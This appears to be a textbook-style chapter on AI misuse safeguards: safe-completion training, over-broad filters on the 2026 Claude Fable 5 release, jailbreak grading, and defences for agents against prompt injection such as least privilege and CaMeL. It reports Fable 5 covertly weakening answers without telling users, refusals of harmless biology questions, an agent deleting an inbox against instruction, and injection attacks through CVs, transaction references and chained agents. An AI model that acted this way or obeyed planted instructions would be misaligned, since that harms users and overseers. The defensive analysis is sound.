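One way to avoid guessing the user's purpose is to judge the answer instead. OpenAI introduced this approach, which it calls safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty of guessing purpose with a question about the battery and wiring needed to set off a firework compound from 25 metres away. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked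 for the same information.

For safe completions, two graders score each answer during reinforcement learning, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

When the reward is a helpfulness score, h, multiplied by a safety score, s, a full answer that breaks the rules might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe answer with general advice might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over the other two.

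The best evidence comes from two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and one trained on safe completions. Human reviewers rated 87% of the refusal model's answers safe and 90% of the safe-completion model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also did better than o3, though those models differ in many other ways. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

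Partial answers can fail legitimate users. In response to the firework question, GPT-5 declined to give any currents, batteries or wire lengths. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered a circuit diagram without numbers, so a licensed display operator would still lack the figures. Reviewers preferred such answers, but they were judging other people's questions. An attacker can also combine several partial answers, as with the separate questions about stealing a car.

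### Verified users and weaker models

A provider can instead check who the user is. Anthropic offers one model as Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters for biology and cybersecurity and is open only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. This lets a company serve a vaccine laboratory without giving everyone else the same help. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a consumer assistant and a platform for verified scientists should have different standards.

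Vetting shows who someone is, which is only indirect evidence of what they will do with an answer. A vetted scientist may have bad intentions or lose control of an account. Vetting also takes time and favours people with an employer who can vouch for them, so a student or an independent researcher may remain subject to the stricter filter. The harm that vetting prevents is harder to measure than a filter's error rate, because a provider rarely learns what people did with the answers.

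A provider can also send blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic does this for many requests that the Fable filters block, as its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains. Each false positive then does less harm, so the provider can justify a lower threshold for blocking. If the weaker model serves four out of five wrongly blocked users just as well, the 50,000 mistakes in the first example leave 10,000 people worse off. They are likely to be those with the hardest questions, who had most reason to choose the stronger model.

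### The price of a lower temperature

Lowering the temperature also makes some failures rarer, but it removes things users want too, because it can't reduce only the unlikely words that do harm. In the three-word example, going from a temperature of 1 to 0.5 makes "Sure" about forty times less likely. The same formula applies when the model writes a poem, so an unusual first word with the same 2% chance can also become forty times rarer.

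Losing variety in a model's answers doesn't matter for a question about delivery times, but it does for someone who wants ten different openings for a short story. At a temperature of zero on a deterministic server, that writer would get the same opening each time they pressed "try again", just as Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers about Richard Feynman.

Variety also helps with hard problems when the answers can be checked. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that passes a set of reliable tests. Twenty independent attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). With a temperature of zero and deterministic serving, all twenty attempts would be identical, so if one failed, all would.

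Repeating a request can also overcome a mistaken refusal, as it did for some of the prompts in Jordan's study. A deterministic system would keep refusing until the person reworded the request. But an attacker couldn't succeed just by repeating a refused request either, which is a good reason to want such a system for dangerous subjects.

An operator with a single task can choose a temperature that suits it. A general-purpose assistant may have to check a medicine dose and suggest names for a boat in the same conversation, and no single temperature is best for both.

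## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: a broad filter on a widely used model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that it knew would catch many harmless requests. Over the next three months it widened the filters once, after the US government intervened, and narrowed them twice. In November it stopped releasing new frontier models, the most capable kind, to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

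### The launch

In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of security teams and companies that run critical software. Models of this class are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the first that anyone could use. Anthropic offered the earlier group Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

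Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

The biology filter was the broadest. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but no longer thought this was enough. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. It did better than specialised protein models, although nobody had trained it for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. So Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It later explained that waiting for a more precise filter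 would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

Anthropic used a wider safety margin for cybersecurity than in any earlier launch. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that, apart from this margin, the classifiers blocked both clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find vulnerabilities.

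Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

### How often the filters stepped in

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. Outsiders who ran their own tests met the filters far more often.

The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice exam questions soon after the model's release. The filter blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The filter blocked all 15 questions on school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. With so few questions, the gap between school biology and virology could be due to chance. The results fit Anthropic's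 account of a filter that stopped nearly all biology.

None of the 15 questions on computer security was blocked either. By the arithmetic for clean tests, this result is consistent with a true block rate as high as 18%. Exam questions about security are also very different from requests to work on real code.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported the experience of organisations that compare models. The company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on long tasks, there were refusals on about 35% of tasks.

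| Measured by | What was counted | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | about 35% |
| Unsigned test | Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |

These figures are consistent. The average is low because most sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking, but a biology teacher in June would have found the model nearly useless for lessons.

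The filters also made it hard to say how good the model was. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's filters had stopped. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. On the company's overall index of economically useful tasks, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

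The gap on GPQA Diamond means that diverted questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly made up about 38% of the test. On exam questions, the fallback therefore recovered most of the score lost to the filter. It may recover less on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, though the two sets of tasks may have differed in difficulty.

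The higher GPQA score is what a user of Anthropic's apps could expect, because the apps switch models automatically. The lower one is closer to what a business would get if it connected its own software to Fable 5 without setting up a fallback. Neither score measures the underlying model by itself, and The Batch points out that Anthropic can retune the filters at any time, which would change both scores.

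### A limit that users could not see

A separate restriction caused the first public controversy. Fable 5's system card, the 319-page document on its safety tests, disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about building frontier AI models, such as those about training infrastructure, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. This figure is separate from the 5% of sessions because these requests did not visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

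Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. The visible filters also drew milder complaints. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but thought its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

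Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and promised to make the limit visible, with a fallback to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives.

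This argument has some merit, because someone who sees a block can reword the request until the block disappears, and a wide margin is one way to make that harder. But an honest user who gets a weakened answer may rely on it, and can't report a mistake they don't know about. Anthropic would therefore have received few complaints about false positives, however many there were. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether.

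### The suspension of June 2026

On Friday 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government seems to have intended this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant the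 model could not stay available.

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier in the meantime. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Someone who kept trying might still get a few answers, but Anthropic expects them to lack the detail an attacker would need.

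Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, searches past conversations for patterns of misuse, and keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days so that it can investigate new attacks. Security engineers call this combination of safeguards defence in depth. It makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker because each one leaves a record. However, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want Anthropic to retain its private questions.

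### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic divides jailbreaks into three grades:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filter should have blocked under its own rules, but only within the safety margin or among the ambiguous requests.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour.
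- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Suppose a filter blocks questions about how locks work, to make sure it stops requests for help with burglary. A trick that gets the language model to explain how a padlock works is minor. A trick that gets it to give instructions for opening one type of safe is narrow, and one that works for any lock in any building is universal.

Anthropic graded the Amazon finding as minor. It reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

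Anthropic has started to draft a common severity score for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily someone could come across the technique. Under the first criterion, a jailbreak becomes less serious as other companies release models with the same abilities. This is sensible for judging how much one model adds to the danger, but it would be a poor guide to the total danger, since every company could excuse its own weakness by pointing to the others.

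### Whether the government had a point

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs Luta Security and has read the Amazon report, thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the model had done what defenders need it to do, and that defenders could not keep up with attackers without such help. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that several of them could do the same work.

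Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went further. He argued in *AI #173* that nobody can separate offensive from defensive skill this finely. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, and anyone who knows where the flaw was can try to exploit it on machines that still have it. He concluded that Anthropic could close the gap only by making Fable 5 worse at programming in general, or by allowing the neighbouring requests so that there was nothing to bypass.

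He also described a problem with wide safety margins. A company that must avoid every false negative has to accept many false positives, which block harmless requests. Sooner or later someone gets around one of these mistaken blocks and obtains a harmless answer, which looks to outsiders like a dangerous failure. This will happen more often as the margin widens.

The government's best argument is that the danger lay in the bypass rather than in its output. The public and restricted versions are the same model, so only the safeguards keep the restricted skills from the public. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that Fable 5 had refused to give some information and then given it when asked differently, and that this matters even if the information was harmless. Mowshowitz compares this view to worrying about a bear that has left its cage, even if it has only eaten two flowers.

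He proposes an experiment in which testers take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos 5 can exploit and the weaker models cannot. Some testers would attack it using Fable 5 and the reported technique, and others using the weaker models. Neither group would know in advance where the flaw was. If the first group did no better, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. This is a better test than comparing answers about easy flaws, because many models can find those, so the comparison cannot show whether the technique helps with hard ones.

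As Mowshowitz predicted, the new classifier made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programming. But it also stopped the reported technique nearly every time, which he had called impossible. He thinks the real danger is Mythos's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack without human help. Combining flaws comes well after finding one, so a filter may be able to block it and still let defenders repair their code.

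Mowshowitz accepts that the government needs the power to take a dangerous model offline, and thinks Anthropic should have complied at once and argued afterwards. Anthropic also supports such a power, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process for using it. But it objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow finding. It argued that applying that standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. This seems right, since no developer has been able to rule out every jailbreak.

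### Narrower filters in August and September

On 7 August, Anthropic announced its rewritten biology rules, which cut biology fallbacks by 85%. How much this reduces total fallbacks depends on what people use a product for. If biology had caused 60% of the fallbacks in a chat app and 10% in a coding tool, total fallbacks would fall by 51% in the chat app and 8.5% in the coding tool.

The change mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday questions, such as what a blood test means. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which by then went to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for research.

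By September, Anthropic listed biology among the subjects with its lowest false-positive rates. In its August announcement, however, Anthropic defined a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's scope, and dual-use research is inside that scope. A chemist designing a legitimate drug can therefore be blocked repeatedly without adding to the rate. To make attacks on the filter more expensive, Anthropic also charges for biology requests that are blocked before any answer appears, so the chemist may have to pay for some of the blocks.

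Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with a changed cybersecurity filter. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users could see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Logan Kelly, on the Waxell company blog, quotes Anthropic as giving this figure as an average for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, compared with Fable 5's previous safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the same figure as a 60% reduction in false positives.

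A 60% drop in interventions can include correct interventions as well as false positives. Suppose the old filter intervened ten times, nine of them by mistake, and the new one intervenes four times on the same requests. If all six of the missing interventions were mistakes, false positives fell by two-thirds and the filter still catches the harmful request. If the correct intervention is among the six, the filter now misses the only harmful request.

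Some of the inconvenience remains in Fable 5.2, the current version. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates in offensive security work. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may trigger the filter again if it is still in the conversation.

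### Different filters for verified users

OpenAI had taken a different approach to cybersecurity. On 7 May, a month before Fable 5 appeared, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced an expansion of the company's scheme for people who defend computer systems. Verified defenders use the ordinary GPT-5.5, but its classifiers refuse fewer of their requests. The classifiers still block activities such as stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

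A smaller group of approved partners can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* reports that it comes with stricter identity checks and more account controls. From 1 June, OpenAI also required approved users to protect their logins against phishing, because anyone who took over a verified account would also get its looser filter.

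Vetting users is a reasonable response to Mowshowitz's point about attack and defence. Anthropic already vetted users for Mythos 5, but far fewer than had a legitimate need. It now runs verification programmes for security and life-science teams, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* invites customers to join them if the filters interfere with their work.

Verification would not have prevented the June suspension. The export controls were based on nationality, not profession, so they also covered Mythos 5, even though only vetted partners could use it. Mowshowitz notes that the order also threatened to cut off the UK AI Security Institute, one of the bodies that had been testing the safeguards.

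### Missed harm

Anthropic's announcements include several figures for how often the filters intervene, but none for how many harmful requests they miss in real use. The 99% figure applies to one known technique. The hours of testing without a universal jailbreak show that one is hard to find, but they provide little evidence about narrow jailbreaks. When Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August, it reported only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

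The rate at which the filter misses harmful requests is hard to measure because such requests are rare and the missed ones aren't flagged. Suppose a filter lets through 100 million requests and 100 of them are harmful. Reviewers who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any. They could do better by searching the stored traffic for suspicious accounts, but they would tend to find the kinds of misuse they already knew to look for.

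A company could still run the same set of disguised harmful requests through the old and new filters and publish how many each missed, which Anthropic has not done. This would not give the miss rate in real use, because attackers choose their own requests, but it would show whether a drop of 85% or 60% came from a better classifier or a more lenient one. Some of the requests that triggered the fallback in those 5% of sessions were presumably harmful, and the fallback rate does not separate them from the mistakes.

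### The pause in November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, a decision Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company did so to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is to last until the company's filters against misuse are better. It applies only to new models, so Fable 5.2 remains available.

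Separately, Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the extra time is for making the model harder to steal and improving its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

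In June, Anthropic faced a similar choice and released Fable 5 with a filter it knew was too broad, so that people in other fields could have the model sooner. The November pause reverses that priority. Biologists and security teams avoid another launch with a filter that blocks much of their work, and attackers get no new public model to try. But people whose requests no filter would have flagged, such as the customers of a furniture shop, also go without the new models.

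## Limiting what an agent can do instead of what it may say

Training and filters are meant to control what a model writes. With an agent, engineers can instead assume that the model may write anything, and use ordinary software to restrict which actions the text can cause. The furniture shop can't list every good or bad answer its assistant might give, but it can write an allowlist of the three things the assistant can do outside the chat window: look up an order, book a delivery and issue a refund. Ordinary code can enforce that list, so this is hard enforcement in Baracaldo's sense.

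### Why models confuse data with instructions

The main reason to distrust an agent's text is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material the agent will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C argues that developers may never be able to stop such attacks completely.

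SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Many early websites built these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. For example, a site might paste the text from a search box into the command "find the customer named ...". In an SQL injection attack, the visitor types a name followed by a second command, such as one to list every customer's address, and the database may carry out both.

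Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The database first receives the command with a blank in it, then the text for the blank. Because the command is already fixed by then, the database treats the text as a name, even if it is a valid command.

A language model has no separate place for data, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction.

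Marking the CV as data, or training the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions, only makes the attack less likely to work. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is even weaker, because an attacker can reword them.

In security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations not to use a model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

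This argument does not rule out a future model that keeps instructions and data apart. But *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that image-recognition systems have a similar weakness, which researchers have not fixed in more than a decade of work.

### Least privilege

Long before language models, security engineers had a rule called least privilege, which is to give each program only the access it needs for its job. David C applied the same thinking to a bank's assistant in an earlier NCSC article, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (2023). In his example, an attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an instruction hidden in the reference. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the transactions, finds the instruction and sends the attacker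 money.

The article advises organisations to design a system so that they could accept the worst outcome its permissions allow. If the bank's assistant can read transactions but not make payments, the worst outcome of this attack is a wrong answer about spending.

The programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at a simple version of the rule, which the NCSC recommends. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A bank would not let a stranger make payments from a customer's account, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's text should not be able to make them either.

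Telling an agent not to do something is no substitute for withholding the permission to do it. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it not to delete anything. She called the incident a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*. Barrientos's *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent* reports that the agent lost her instruction when its software condensed the conversation to save space. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

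If the agent had lacked permission to delete email, losing the instruction would not have mattered. Microsoft advises businesses to put controls outside the agent's reach, because an agent may be able to bypass any control in an environment it can change.

### Fixed formats and typed tool calls

Engineers can narrow a permission further by restricting the format of the model's output. Before the model's next token is picked, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, whereas training can only make unwanted tokens rarer. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the model cannot output anything else.

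A typed tool call does the same for actions, because the tool accepts only certain kinds of value. The shop's refund tool might take an order number, an amount and one of five reasons for the refund. Ordinary code then checks that the order belongs to the customer and that the amount is no more than they paid. The assistant could still promise £4,000 for a lamp, but the tool would not pay it. The assistant could also refund the wrong lamp, since a correctly formed request can be a mistake.

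Restricting the format of each step's output can also stop a hidden instruction from reaching the next step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads every file and also sends the email, instructions in a malicious file could make it send private documents to an attacker. In their safer design, a separate copy of the model reads each file and can return only whether it is an invoice, so at worst a malicious file is sent to the accounts department with the invoices.

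Some tools are too general for an allowlist to help much. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is under the pointer. An allowlist that includes "click anywhere" or "run any command" therefore permits almost everything the computer can do.

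### Separating reading from acting

The invoice design is one of six patterns in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

The strictest pattern lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions but never shows it the results. For example, a customer types "I can't log in", and the model selects the link to the password page. Instructions hidden in outside data can't affect the model because it never reads that data, but the model can do little more than a menu would.

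In a looser pattern, the model writes a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their manager, the plan has two steps: read the calendar, then email the manager. The software carries out these steps and no others. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's text.

Another pattern removes text from the model's context once it is no longer needed. A customer might ask the price of a sofa and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the question into a database search and deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer, so the model no longer has the instruction.

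In 2023, Willison proposed a stronger separation that uses two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers under labels, and the privileged model can refer to the labels but can't read the answers. For example, the privileged model can tell the software to email answer 1 to the manager, and the software inserts the text only when it sends the email.

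CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops this idea. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software runs the program, calls the quarantined model where necessary, and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the call against a policy written for that tool. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

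### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

CaMeL's central guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as keeping the choice and order of an agent's tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a branch. CaMeL also guarantees that every tool call obeys any policies the operator has written.

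These guarantees don't require a model to recognise an attack, so they cover wordings that nobody has tried. They don't ensure that what the agent writes is true, and they depend on the user's own request being safe. Tallam and Miller (2025) note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that information can also leak indirectly. For example, if a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

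The guarantees for a single agent also do not carry over to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents that each used CaMeL. A coordinating agent got details of job applicants from a database agent, then asked a third agent to email a summary to a colleague. This request included an instruction planted in the database, so the third agent also emailed the details to an outsider. CaMeL treats any user's request as trusted, and the third agent treated the coordinating agent's request the same way.

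The fix was to pass instructions and data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query does. In tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and none with the fix. The 0.2% is an average over a fixed set of attacks, so it is a poor guide to how often an attacker who looks for the cases that work would succeed.

CaMeL's main drawback is that agents finish fewer tasks. Estimates of the completion rate vary widely on AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents use simulated tools such as email and calendars. Tallam and Miller give a rate of 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. That test used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

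Foerster and colleagues compared their agents, which operate a computer through its screen, with and without the defence. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it has to specify in advance what to do in every situation it can anticipate. Plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo.

Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the tasks that software could mark. With the defence and a planner directing it, it completed 31 of those 109 in a single attempt. It completed 62 in at least one of five attempts, but a user would need a way to tell which attempt had worked. A small open model lost much less, probably because a much stronger model now wrote its plans. It completed 60 of 339 tasks without the defence and 51 with it in a single attempt.

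These losses may shrink. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version of the defence caused smaller losses in stronger models, and the models in both studies are already old. But no planner can write the steps in advance if they are in the untrusted text itself, as when a user asks an agent to do whatever a client's email requests.

### An email assistant, one permission at a time

A solicitor connects an assistant to her work email. It can read new messages, search old ones, open web pages, email colleagues, email outsiders, invite outsiders to meetings and delete messages for good. Anyone who knows her address can send the assistant text to read. The table shows what happens if her firm removes these permissions one after another:

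| Permission removed | Harm prevented | Feature lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete messages for good | Permanent loss of letters | Clearing out old newsletters |
| Email outsiders | False promises sent to clients | Replying to clients |
| Invite outsiders to meetings | Strangers in confidential meetings | Arranging meetings with clients |
| Open web pages | Leaks of letters to strangers | Checking train times |
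| Email colleagues | Fake requests in her name | Reminding colleagues of deadlines |
| Search old messages | Details of one case in a draft about another | Finding what a client agreed in March |
| Read new messages | Misleading summaries | Everything else |

Leaks to strangers stop only at the fourth step. After the firm blocks email to outsiders, a hijacked assistant could still paste a letter into a meeting invitation. If the firm blocks invitations to outsiders too, the assistant could open a web page with the text in its address, where the site's owner would find it. A leak requires access to private messages, a hostile instruction and a way to send the messages out, so the firm has to consider the assistant's permissions together.

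Few solicitors would want an assistant that can't reply to clients, but narrower limits can keep some of the features. The assistant could move unwanted messages to a folder that the mail software empties after 30 days, so that the solicitor can recover a message deleted by mistake within that time. It could also draft replies for the solicitor to send.

Another option is to let the assistant read only its correspondence with a client before replying to them. If the client has planted an instruction, the reply can reveal only messages that the client has already seen. This follows Willison and Bista's rule about privileges. The assistant could still promise the client something false.

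### Guards and small operating domains

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, take a safety engineer's approach to the same question. To them, assurance means having good reason to believe that a harmful failure will happen, say, no more than once in a million uses. One way to get it is to study and train the AI until its own behaviour justifies that belief, but they consider this infeasible at present. The other is to assume little about the AI and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can check thoroughly.

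The solicitor's firm could use a guard of perhaps ten lines of code that rejects any email to an address outside the firm. The risk of a leak by email then depends on those ten lines and the mail software around them. The firm can show that such leaks are rare without collecting 3 million clean answers from the model, and its evidence still holds when the provider updates the model.

A guard can stop only the failures it can detect. It can check whether an email address belongs to the firm, but not whether the legal advice in the email is right. Makers of driverless cars face a similar problem, because a guard that prevents collisions must locate other vehicles, which itself takes AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of guards, with conventional software at the bottom. They also suggest micro-ODDs, small versions of the operational design domains that car makers use.

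For the email assistant, one small domain might be confirming meeting times with colleagues. The assistant would supply a date and a time, and the software would insert them into a fixed message. The firm could let it send these messages without approval and add other domains later, each with its own guard. A person would still have to approve anything outside these domains.

For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on recovering from failures than on preventing all of them. The folder that keeps messages for 30 days is a simple example of recovery. Recovery doesn't help with a leaked letter, because the firm can't make a stranger forget its contents.

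### Dots and Muse

The personal agents that OpenAI and Meta launched in September 2026 are harder to restrict because their appeal comes from broad access. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Meta's Muse can connect to a user's email, car and home. It can also write its own connections to other services, so Meta can't list in advance everything it may do.

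*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. Each user's Muse has its own virtual computer, where the agent works in an isolated section without access to real passwords. A separate program called Sentinel controls all contact with the outside world, and the agent cannot override it. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers each action and asks the user if none does. These permissions form an allowlist that grows as the user approves more actions.

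Users can let Muse, Meta's AI agent, read from a service without changing anything there, and can limit a permission to one task, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). They must approve each purchase separately, even if they have connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Meta still expects Muse to make mistakes, and offers up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

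OpenAI gives each dot its own computer, lets users set rules for it and runs a separate check before the dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). In November the company began letting a limited number of adult subscribers in the US use dots to complete purchases, as Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) reports.

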